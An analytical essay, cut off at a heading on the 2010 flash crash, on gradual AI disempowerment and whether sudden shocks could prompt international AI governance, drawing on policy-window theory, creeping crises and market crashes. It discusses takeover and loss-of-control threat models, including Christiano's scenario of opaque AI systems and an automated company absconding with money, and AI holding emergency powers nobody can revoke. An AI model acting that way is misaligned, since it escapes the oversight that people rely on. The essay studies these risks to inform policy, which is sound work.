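# Sudden shocks during gradual AI disempowerment and the openings they create for international action

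## Gradual disempowerment, focusing events and policy windows

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) developed the idea as a contrast to the older picture of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful system abruptly seizes control. The paper argues that people in general can end up with very little say in how the world runs even if every AI system works as its owner wants.

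In a separate body of research, political scientists have tried since the 1980s to explain why governments often neglect a well-documented problem for years and then legislate soon after a disaster. They call disasters that have this effect focusing events.

One hope for international AI rules is that a shock will achieve what summits have not. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report from the London institute Chatham House, that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore, and that an AI crisis could create a narrow opening for it. It is much less clear whether a gradual loss of control would ever cause such a crisis.

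### Why institutions might stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies and governments serve ordinary people. One reason is that people control them explicitly, through means such as voting and choosing what to buy. Another is that these institutions need people's cooperation. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers, and most of the population to obey the law most of the time. People who can withhold something necessary have leverage, even if they have never had a vote.

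AI could remove the need for human workers. If software and robots do the work more cheaply, firms that keep their human staff will lose business to firms that don't, and ministries and armies will face similar pressure. This can happen without anyone wanting the overall result. Politicians and companies respect the explicit controls partly because people can cause trouble by refusing to work, so those controls would weaken even if they remained formally in place.

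Losses in one area then speed up losses in the others. Companies that take a larger share of the economy's income can spend more on lobbying and on shaping what people read and watch. People who get their news and advice from AI systems may ask different things of their politicians, who write the rules under which the companies grow.

In an imaginary country that raises most of its revenue from taxes on wages, a general strike reduces revenue immediately and poor schooling reduces it later. Even a finance minister who cares nothing for the citizens therefore has reason to keep them educated, healthy and employed. Suppose AI firms then take over most paid work across twenty years, and the treasury replaces the lost income tax with a tax on AI profits. The budget still balances and may even grow, but revenue now depends on data centres, electricity and the goodwill of a few companies that can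 threaten to leave. A teachers' strike now costs the treasury nothing. The public has lost influence gradually, without anyone deciding in any particular year to stop listening to it. Elections still take place, and a party can still campaign for better schools, but its opponents can correctly reply that the state would earn more by spending the money on power stations.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a country to a rentier state, which lives off oil or similar income and so depends little on its citizens' labour. The comparison is useful, but the paper exaggerates in claiming that most people in states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is plainly untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent heavily on their citizens, though those citizens have little power to make them do so. Norway, by contrast,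 was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Much therefore depends on whether institutions that developed while governments needed people can outlast that need. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to erode. The oil states can't show whether this is right, because even Norway still relies on human workers, officials and soldiers.

The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is about power more than welfare. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. It rates human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong effective influence). The scale is conceptual shorthand, and the paper notes that deciding which forms of influence count is partly a value judgment. The paper's condition for permanence is more useful than the scale. Disempowerment is permanent only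 if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A society with a low score could therefore still recover, and a shock can help only while some means of restoring influence remains.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the decline would be smooth. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that corrects them, so society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight over it, which should produce reversals and sudden breaks. This objection seems fair. If it is right, visible shocks become more likely, but the people who resist could still lose. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI's growing influence over culture would make it harder for people to coordinate resistance, and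 they write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Three streams and a window

The standard account of how neglected problems get attention comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book on agenda-setting drew on interviews with people in American health and transport policy. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, give a compact summary. Kingdon pictured three streams of activity, each running largely without regard to the others:

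- The problem stream holds the various conditions competing for policymakers' attention.
- The policy stream holds proposed solutions, some of which have been around for years.
- The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want, and what elected officials take the national mood to be.

A policy window opens when a problem, an available solution and a favourable political climate coincide, making change possible for a limited period. Connecting the three takes work, and Kingdon called the people who do it "policy entrepreneurs". They typically already favour a solution and are looking for a problem to attach it to.

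Many problems first show up in indicators, which are statistics such as the unemployment rate, or in feedback from existing programmes. Often that is not enough, and the problem needs a push, which Kingdon called a focusing event. He used the term loosely to cover a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or even a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (1997) narrowed the idea enough to test it in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His definition, which DeLeo and colleagues reproduce, has five parts.

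- The event is sudden. People discover the problem in alarm, and those with something to lose have little time to prepare an explanation.
- It is relatively rare. Things that happen every week turn into statistics.
- It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. A near miss can therefore qualify.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community of interest. Kingdon's example was the air crash, which kills many people in one place, while car accidents kill people a few at a time. As Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, points out, this is why aviation policy is more prone to focusing events than road policy, even though flying is safer.
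- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time, so nobody in government can manage the news in advance.

Strictly, this defines a *potential* focusing event. Nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will attract, and many disasters lead to no change. Birkland looks for effects over the following two years.

### The Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, sailing outside the normal shipping lanes to avoid ice, ran aground on Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska. It lost about 10.9 million gallons of crude oil within six hours, and the oil eventually reached more than 1,100 miles of coastline, according to the incident record of the US oceans agency, NOAA (*T/V Exxon Valdez; Bligh Reef, Prince William Sound, Alaska*).

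By then, Congress had failed for fourteen years to pass a law on oil spill cleanup. Oil spills were a known problem and legislators had bills available, so Kingdon's problem and policy streams were already in place. The spill added public anger. Broadcasters could send pictures of oiled birds and sea mammals from Alaska in real time, and Birkland wonders whether the same accident twenty years earlier would have had the same influence. The setting also mattered, because a spill in an industrial harbour would have looked like further damage to a place that was already spoiled. Environmental groups began appearing before congressional committees more often, and oil industry representatives less often. The disagreements between the House and the Senate shrank to four main ones, over international protocols, double hulls for tankers, the liability of cargo owners, and the roles of states and private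 industry in responding to spills.

Even so, nearly seventeen months passed before the Oil Pollution Act became law. Mulkern (2010), in *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*, rounds this up to 18 and notes that it took so long even though Democrats, Republicans, industry and environmental groups agreed that the country needed legislation. Later spills added to the pressure for a law. NOAA counts three more tanker spills in American coastal waters over two days in June 1989. In June 1990 the *Mega Borg* released 5.1 million gallons into the Gulf of Mexico, and on 28 July a collision in the Houston Ship Channel released at least 700,000 more. The Senate approved the final text five days after the collision. NOAA records votes of 99 to 0 in the Senate and 360 to 0 in the House, and President George H. W. Bush signed the Act on 18 August. This sequence fits research cited by DeLeo and colleagues,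 which finds that accumulated experience, rather than a single event, tends to open policy windows.

According to Voteview's *Key Vote 101st Congress*, the Act made whoever spills oil liable for the cost of removing it and for the economic and environmental damage. It also established a compensation fund and phased in double hulls. In 1992, three years after the accident, the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, modified its own convention on pollution from ships, according to the law firm Blank Rome's *The Legacy of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*. By then the United States, whose ports tanker owners could hardly avoid, had already legislated on its own.

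The case is close to the most that a focusing event can achieve. It had vivid pictures, an obvious culprit, long-prepared bills and almost no organised opposition to having a law. Birkland's general lesson is that focusing events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but do not create new politics and policies by themselves.

### Warning shots and crisis bodies

Writers on AI safety call a useful shock a "warning shot", meaning a limited AI-caused harm or alarming incident that could prompt action before a catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) collects several competing definitions, including one that requires a warning shot to be a global catastrophe and to reduce existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. Under that definition, an incident that people ignored would not be a warning shot. Saying that the incident *could*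 prompt action avoids this problem, as Birkland's "potential" does.

A crisis body is an international institution or network with a mandate to detect, declare or coordinate the response to an emergency. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has formal duties under two treaties that followed the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and the other on assistance after them. Another crisis body is the Financial Stability Board, which was created in response to the 2007–08 financial crisis and has crisis coordination arrangements that Chatham House thinks could extend to financial shocks involving AI.

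According to *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, no international body is designated to coordinate responses to AI incidents, and there is no standard procedure for reporting them across jurisdictions. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident needs more than a national response, and proposed a framework to fill the gap.

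### An emergency that may never look like one

Gradual disempowerment fits Birkland's definition badly. The process is not sudden, and its harm falls on nearly everyone over decades, so no particular place or group stands out as the victim. Officials and the public could not learn of it at the same moment, because no single event would reveal it. The evidence would come from indicators such as the share of national income that goes to wages or the proportion of government decisions that no official reviews. The imaginary treasury would publish a table each year showing slightly less revenue from taxes on wages than the year before. Nobody has settled which figure in that table should trigger a duty to notify anyone, as a nuclear accident triggers a duty to notify the IAEA.

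The Chatham House report does not really deal with gradual disempowerment. Its leading examples of an AI crisis are financial markets that freeze, autonomous weapons that cross agreed red lines, and model failures that show humans have less control than assumed. It does discuss systemic risks, such as dependence on a few model providers, but there too the crisis begins when the providers fail at the same time. If the providers never failed and people mattered less each year, nothing would trigger the responses that the report recommends preparing.

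Slow problems can get attention without a single dramatic event. DeLeo and colleagues class the COVID-19 pandemic as a slow-onset, long-duration crisis. They find that it had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the American media, even though it did not meet the classic definition of a focusing event. They also note that when indicators accumulate fast enough, the effect resembles that of a sudden shock. But the pandemic had a daily death count, and disempowerment has no comparable number.

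Attention to shocks may even do harm. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, argues that institutions that chase visible crises use up the staff and money they need for slow ones, then delegate more to AI because human deliberation looks expensive. The paper is short and theoretical, supported by simulations, and does not establish that any real government behaves this way. Still, it gives reason to doubt that more crises would automatically lead to more action on their cause.

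None of this rules out shocks along the way. Research on accumulative risk and on creeping crises suggests that slow erosion can end in abrupt failures, and such a failure might show people the process behind it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, offers a starting point for judging the odds. On its account a successful warning shot has to be likely, timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected; people have to attribute it to AI; it has to provoke hostility to further AI development rather than enthusiasm; and a policy response has to be available. The post is about superintelligence, and it concludes that an adequate warning shot may well never come. Adapted to a slow loss of influence and to international action, the chain looks roughly like this:

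1. **The process produces shocks.** Some of the decline has to surface as sudden, visible events.

2. **A shock holds attention.** It has to stay on the agenda long enough for governments to negotiate, and many disasters do not.

3. **People recognise AI, or reliance on AI, as a cause.** Otherwise a market crash that began with automated trading may go down in history as a banking failure.

4. **They conclude that humans should have more control.** They might instead decide that the failed system needed better AI.

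5. **A response is ready.** Someone has drafted an agreement, and some institution has the standing to bring governments together over it.

6. **The governments that matter agree to it.** For frontier AI this means above all the United States and China.

7. **The agreement reaches the underlying problem.** The *Exxon Valdez* gave the world safer tankers. Public concern about climate change also rose soon afterwards, but AI Impacts judges that this was mostly unrelated to the spill.

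8. **The rules take effect in time.** The point of no return is the time after which people can no longer regain the influence they have lost, and rules that arrive later than that are useless.

Some invented numbers illustrate how demanding this is. If a shock has occurred and each of the seven remaining links has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it have held, the chance of useful international action is about 21%. With three independent shocks, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 50%. Real shocks would not be independent, however. Governments that refuse to negotiate after the first will probably refuse after the second, and the lack of a draft agreement would hinder the response to both. People would also have less influence with which to respond to each later shock.

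## How a slow loss of control can produce sudden shocks

Slow causes can have abrupt effects. Suppose a steel bridge can bear 60 tonnes when it opens, and rust reduces that limit by two tonnes every year. The heaviest lorries that cross it weigh 20 tonnes. Drivers notice nothing for two decades, and then a lorry of the usual weight brings the bridge down. Inspecting only the lorry would explain very little about the collapse, because rust had been weakening the bridge since it opened.

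A gradual loss of human influence could produce sudden events in this way and in at least three others, or it could produce hardly any.

### Thresholds

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts the older picture of an abrupt AI takeover, which she calls decisive, with the accumulative hypothesis, which resembles the rusting bridge. On this hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Researchers usually class these disruptions as social or ethical harms, and few of them look existential on their own.

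Kasirzadeh draws the contrast between decisive and accumulative catastrophe as a graph. The decisive line jumps once, while the accumulative line climbs in a zigzag, dipping during partial recoveries, and eventually crosses a critical threshold. She doesn't offer the graph as a forecast, and its time axis has no units. The early rises matter most to anyone hoping to make use of a shock, because they represent disruptions that a society survives and could learn from. The recoveries are welcome but may persuade people that the problem has gone away.

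She describes four steps by which a disturbance becomes a collapse. First, something small goes wrong, such as a software bug in one AI model. Second, the effects spread to whatever depends on the affected component. Third, they grow, either because other systems build on the faulty output or because one component's failure overloads its neighbours. Finally, the whole network shifts suddenly into a different state, much as glass holds under rising pressure and then shatters.

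Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of global wealth, and the world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, riots follow, years of disinformation make order harder to restore, and regional conflicts grow into wars. This is the most visible shock in the scenario, but it is the least useful for diplomacy because governments are by then too busy with their own breakdowns to coordinate a global response.

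The scenario is a rather weak illustration of the hypothesis. The distinctive part of the hypothesis is that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster even in a healthy one.

Kasirzadeh does answer two other objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that none of them was as interconnected as today's world, in which COVID-19 quickly grew from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. The second is that nobody could track so many small disruptions and predict their combined effect. She treats this complexity as a reason to build better monitoring. That is sensible, but it doesn't resolve the objection, because nobody can currently say where the thresholds are, and she leaves that question for other work.

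Collapse also differs somewhat from disempowerment, since a society that no longer needs people might run very well. In that case, people's ability to step in would have weakened from disuse, and they may not find out until they try.

### Failures that happen together

Suppose ten banks each have an AI system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing badly in a given year. If the systems fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is (10⁻³)¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰, which is effectively never. If all ten banks use the same model, and a failure of that model hits every bank, the chance is 1 in 1,000.

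| | Ten independent systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that at least one bank's system fails | about 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance per year that all ten fail | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻³ |
| Average number of bank failures per year | 0.01 | 0.01 |

As the last row shows, sharing a model leaves the average number of failures unchanged but concentrates them in one rare event. With independent systems, one of the ten banks gets into trouble about once a century, almost always alone, and the other nine can look after its customers while it recovers. With the shared model, nothing goes wrong in 999 years out of every thousand, but in the remaining year all ten banks fail together and the country loses its banking system.

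Reality is less extreme than this, because banks with human staff aren't independent either. They lend into the same economy and copy one another's mistakes, so their risk of failing together was always higher than 10⁻³⁰. But even a small shared risk makes joint failure much more likely. If a tenth of each system's risk comes from something all ten share, such as a data supplier, the chance of losing all ten is still about 1 in 10,000 a year.

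Backups have the same weakness. Dung and Mai discuss it in connection with AI safety techniques, which developers increasingly combine in layers so that one can fail without disaster. The layers help less if they fail for the same reasons. Similarly, a bank that buys a backup model trained on the same data as its main one gets little extra protection.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), a LessWrong post, applies the idea to a whole civilisation. In its scenario, AI systems come to advise on policy, provide health care and serve in the armed forces. They do this work very well, although nobody understands their internal workings. Occasionally one fails blatantly, as when an automated company runs off with the money. People fix the small failures, and the fixes prevent medium-sized ones. Meanwhile, automation spreads until society could not recover if many systems failed together.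 If this prediction is right, people waiting for a medium-sized failure as a warning will not get one.

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote about high-risk technologies in the 1980s, explained why some systems are prone to failures that spread. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways that designers and operators can't fully foresee. They are also tightly coupled, which means that steps follow each other with too little time or slack for anyone to intervene. Drawing on Perrow's work, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2021) add in *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* that complexity hides a developing breakdown from experts as well as the public, which gives it time to grow.

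Replacing people with AI probably increases both properties. Systems that act on one another's output add interactions that no one designed. They also act so quickly that there is little time to reconsider, as automated trading showed in the 2010 "flash crash". A clerk who delays a large payment is inefficient, but the delay gives someone else time to spot a mistake. Clerks at different banks also tend to make different mistakes. Banks don't hire clerks for these benefits, so they won't count the loss of them when they replace clerks with AI.

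### Lost skills and missing fallbacks

The fault that causes a shock may be ordinary. For example, the control room of a regional electricity network might use scheduling software that fails once a year. The staff used to do the scheduling by hand, so they restore power within 20 minutes. Over fifteen years, the software improves until it fails only once a decade. The company stops training people to schedule by hand because they almost never need to, and the older staff retire. The next time the software fails, the region loses power for 48 hours.

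The software is now ten times as reliable, yet the average time without power has risen from 20 minutes a year to nearly five hours. The lost time also comes all at once. An annual nuisance has become much more like what Birkland calls a focusing event, which is sudden, rare, harmful and confined to one area.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a companion to their position paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a process that would make this worse, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. Once people expect AI to take over a task, firms have less reason to teach it and individuals have less reason to learn it, so the skill can decline before AI can do the task. The shortage of skilled people then strengthens the case for automation.

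People may lose understanding as well as skill. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that financial markets could become too fast for people to take part in, and that AI systems could draft laws too complex for people to follow. Oversight boards might need AI systems to explain what other AI systems had done. A fault would then last longer because nobody could work out what had gone wrong or fix it by hand.

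All of this could be avoided. Airlines make pilots use simulators to rehearse emergencies that most of them will never face in the air, and regulators could require similar drills at banks and power companies. But drills cost money every year and are very rarely needed. A firm under pressure from competitors will be tempted to cut them, and for a long time the decision will look like a good one.

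### Facts that stay hidden

Sometimes a shock comes from a change in what people know, without anything breaking. Suppose a ministry introduces an AI system that recommends who should receive disability benefits, while officials keep the final decision. Within a few years, they are approving 998 of every thousand recommendations without opening the file. Everyone in the office knows this, but almost nobody outside does until an auditor publishes the figure six years after the system was introduced. The public then learns of six years of change at once, although the ministry is working as it did the day before.

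The size of such a shock depends on how far people's beliefs are from the truth, so it can grow for as long as the secret lasts. Disclosure also fits Birkland's definition better than the underlying process does, but not perfectly, because some officials will have known all along and may have prepared excuses.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) gives two examples of events that abruptly changed how politicians saw an old problem. AIDS had been killing Americans for years, but the Reagan administration began to define the epidemic as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. In the Netherlands, experts had long warned that drug gangs were growing more violent and that their money threatened the integrity of public institutions, but politicians did not make organised crime a priority. In September 2019, Derk Wiersum, a lawyer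 for a key witness against a gang leader, was murdered outside his home in Amsterdam. The next day politicians professed shock and called for a comprehensive approach.

The two events drew attention to facts about AIDS and Dutch gangs that were already available to anyone who looked. This is mildly encouraging, because much of the evidence for gradual disempowerment would also be in public documents that few people read. But people sometimes conceal a problem deliberately. In the 2021 book by Boin and colleagues, the chapter on earthquakes in the Dutch province of Groningen is subtitled "Organized Suppression of a Creeping Crisis".

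### Creeping crises

A creeping crisis, in the definition that Boin and colleagues propose, is a threat to widely shared values or to life-sustaining systems. It has four further features:

- It develops over time and across different places.
- Precursor events, smaller incidents that point to the larger threat, foreshadow it.
- Politicians and the public pay it varying amounts of attention.
- The authorities deal with it only partly, or not enough.

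The definition combines two older ways of thinking about crises. In the first, a crisis is a real and growing danger, whatever anyone thinks of it, while in the second, a crisis begins only when people share a sense of urgent threat. In a creeping crisis, the danger can grow for years before people feel that urgency.

An earlier typology by 't Hart and Boin sorts crises by how quickly they begin and how quickly they end.

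| | Fast closure | Slow closure |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast onset** | Fast-burning | Long-shadow |
| **Slow onset** | Cathartic | Slow-burning, or creeping |

The Cuban missile crisis is the classic fast-burning crisis. Climate change and refugee flows are creeping crises, the opposite type, which keep producing outbursts without being resolved. People who expect a shock to bring about AI rules are in effect hoping for a cathartic crisis, in which a long build-up ends in a dramatic event and then a settlement. The record of creeping crises suggests that this is optimistic, since forest fires have drawn attention to climate change many times without the problem being solved.

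Creeping crises can also weaken the institutions that have to deal with them. When such a crisis erupts, officials can't credibly say that nobody saw it coming, because it had been visible for years. Boin and colleagues therefore expect the public to lose faith in its leaders and in the bodies that should have prevented the crisis. A government that wanted to negotiate an AI agreement after a shock might then have less authority to do so than it had before.

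Classifying gradual disempowerment as a creeping crisis doesn't show that precursor events are coming, because the definition of a creeping crisis already includes them. Case studies can't settle the question either. The 2021 book covers antimicrobial resistance, the WannaCry cyberattack, migration, COVID-19 and several other problems, most of which had already made headlines when they were written about. A slow decline that never caused an incident would be much less likely to be included.

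### Why there might be few shocks

Capable AI could also make life smoother. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder form of the process, relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off while their influence shrinks. A state that relied on AI for much of its administration and policing might have less crime, less petty corruption, higher revenue and better public services. The economy would grow fast, and citizens could share the gains through investments or government payments.

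Accidents might become rarer, because a system good enough to replace a power station's staff can presumably spot many faults sooner than they would. Unrest might become rarer too. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could help security services predict protests and shut them down before they put real pressure on a government. Official figures might even improve, because in the slow version of failure in Christiano's post, society pursues goals that are easy to measure at the expense of more important ones that aren't.

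In the United States, as of late 2026, the clearest signs of job losses have been gaps in statistics, though people might expect job losses to be the most dramatic part of the process. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The researchers extended the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment and found that the country has about 31.9 million such jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million expected from the trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

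The researchers attribute the gap to employers not hiring people, rather than to layoffs, which makes it very hard to see. Reporters can cover a factory closure because it has a date, a place to visit and people to interview, but they have none of these when a company decides not to advertise a job.

AI is only a possible cause. The researchers also point to higher interest rates and to firms reversing their pandemic hiring spree, and office employment might have strayed from its old trend anyway. According to the subtitle of their report in the Burning Glass Institute's *All Research* listing, AI is both narrowing entry to office careers and opening new routes between jobs.

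There is some sign of that narrowing. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. If AI is responsible, this could worsen the problem of missing fallbacks, because people who never get a junior job won't have the experience to take over when a system fails fifteen years later.

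Other studies find harm that is just as undramatic. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI start out with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they move into lower-paying sectors. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a white paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. In those where people use AI most, real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The paper estimates that 5.8 million workers lose at least $28 billion a year in total, or about $4,800 each. It also estimates that low-paid workers bear most of this loss, and for them the sum is serious. But the loss would not be visible on any single payslip, because it consists largely of pay rises that workers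 did not receive.

One study finds an effect on employment and the other finds none, perhaps because new graduates and established workers are in different positions. The public is unlikely to experience an effect as a shock if economists need careful comparisons to detect it and then disagree about what it is.

Yet this is how workers' loss of leverage would show up. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three presidents, who says tight labour markets matter because workers with several offers can demand better pay and conditions. When offers become scarce, workers lose that power without any strike or lockout.

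The case for expecting few shocks is strongest where influence depends on many separate decisions, as in hiring and pay, because these add up to a gradual trend. It is weaker for power grids, payment systems and armed forces, which either work on a given day or don't. A long period without shocks would be little evidence that they won't happen, since in the example of the ten banks, the shared model causes no shock in 999 years out of a thousand.

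### Whether people would stay passive

People could cause a shock themselves by resisting AI. In an August 2026 critique, Jedlička faults both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for leaving out resistance, and points to historical precedents. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička sees the beginnings of something similar in union bargaining over AI in the creative industries, hunger strikes and attempts to poison training data. The workers threatened this time are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

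Such revolts can be sudden even when the grievance grows slowly. Ideas can spread quickly while the conditions behind them worsen steadily, and the people involved often don't see a revolution coming. Jedlička accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts them.

Even the expectation of very powerful AI could disrupt a society before the technology exists, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, the hypothetical start of runaway AI progress. The term applies only once the reaction is strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest or delay alone would not qualify.

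The criticism is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose zigzag allows for recoveries and who does mention citizens resisting surveillance. But in her account, their resistance leads governments to watch them more closely, so it too makes things worse. Kulveit's group answers that AI-equipped security services could suppress a revolt. Which side is right may depend on when workers rebel. They can do a lot of damage by staying at home while the economy still needs them, but after that they have mainly their numbers.

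Unrest also might not lead to better rules. Jedlička notes that a suppressed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. The Luddites got the government's attention, but their direct impact was short-lived. Jedlička acknowledges that the critique offers no method for predicting when resistance would succeed.

### Symptoms, triggers and unrelated accidents

An AI shock can stand in three different relations to gradual disempowerment, and news coverage on the day will probably not distinguish them.

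Some shocks would be symptoms of the gradual loss of control, meaning that they would not have happened, or would have been much less severe, if people had kept their former role. The 48-hour blackout is one, because staff with the old skills would have ended it in 20 minutes. The ministry scandal is another, and a revolt by people who have lost their livelihoods or their say in decisions would also count. Symptoms are the most useful shocks for anyone seeking an international agreement, because an honest inquiry into one leads back to the loss of control, and they can occur while people still have the means to reverse it.

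Other shocks would be triggers, which push a weakened society past the point of no return. The attack on the power grids in Kasirzadeh's scenario is one. A trigger need not involve collapse, and most people might even remember it as a success. For example, during a financial panic, a government might give an AI system emergency powers over the economy because no official could act fast enough, then find a year later that nobody could take the powers back.

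The same event can be both a symptom of lost control and a trigger for further loss, depending on how far the decline has gone. If ten banks that relied on the same AI model failed, a country that still had experienced bankers and a working legislature would be frightened but would learn from it. The same failure might make the loss of control permanent in a country that had neither.

Some AI accidents have nothing to do with disempowerment. A chatbot could give lethal medical advice, or a terrorist could use a model to help design a pathogen, in a society where people had lost no influence at all. Such accidents may well be more common than symptoms of disempowerment and easier to understand, and governments might respond to one with rules that also helped with the slower problem. But they would have to choose to do so, because the obvious response to the chatbot is a set of standards for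 medical chatbots. A country could adopt and enforce those standards while its officials continued to approve 998 files in every thousand without reading them.

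## Market crashes and infrastructure failures

Markets and computer networks are probably among the first places where a loss of human control would cause sudden shocks, because people already let software make many of the fastest decisions there. Both have failed abruptly several times since 2010. In most cases the worst was over within a day, and none led to a binding international agreement.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

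For about twenty minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, some American shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, spent nearly five months reconstructing what happened. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints most of the summary of their joint report.

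The trouble started with the E-Mini, an electronically traded futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth about $50,000. Fears about Greek government debt had already made it a bad day, and by 2:30 p.m. the standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. Then events moved quickly:

- At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.
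- High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably the buyers of the first batch.
- Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold heavily too, and the price fell 3%. Other firms bought the cheapened futures and sold shares against them, which carried the fall into the stock market.
- In the 15 seconds before 2:45:28 the price dropped another 1.7%. Offers to buy were down to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.
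- At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.
- By about 3:00, most shares were back at sensible prices.

The Dow Jones index had fallen by nearly 1,000 points but closed only 348 points down. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

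The selling program's instructions explain much of the speed. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. If other traders then passed contracts among themselves until volume reached 50,000, it would sell 4,500, even though no new buyers had arrived. Something like this happened in 14 seconds just before the halt, when high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

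The same company had made a sale of this size within the previous year. That time it traded partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes for the whole sale on 6 May.

People still controlled the market in principle, but they couldn't act quickly enough. Many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could decide whether to continue. Staff had to work out whether their data was wrong, how much they had lost, whether the exchanges would cancel the trades, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about. Pausing was a sensible precaution for any one firm, but when many paused at once, hardly anyone was left to buy. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only some of their shares, because volume had risen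 nearly tenfold.

*The Flash Crash* examined every regular E-Mini trade during market hours from 3 to 6 May and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices collapsed. These firms and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, too few to absorb the 75,000 that the fund company wanted to sell. The crash is a small example of what Kulveit's group fears on a larger scale, where systems that each work as their owners want produce a bad overall result.

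The paper gives the official account only limited support, because the regulators' staff had drawn on an early version of it. There is also some doubt about how much the one big sale contributed to the crash, because the program had sold less than half its contracts when the price hit bottom and sold the rest as the market rose. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year.

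### A national remedy in five weeks

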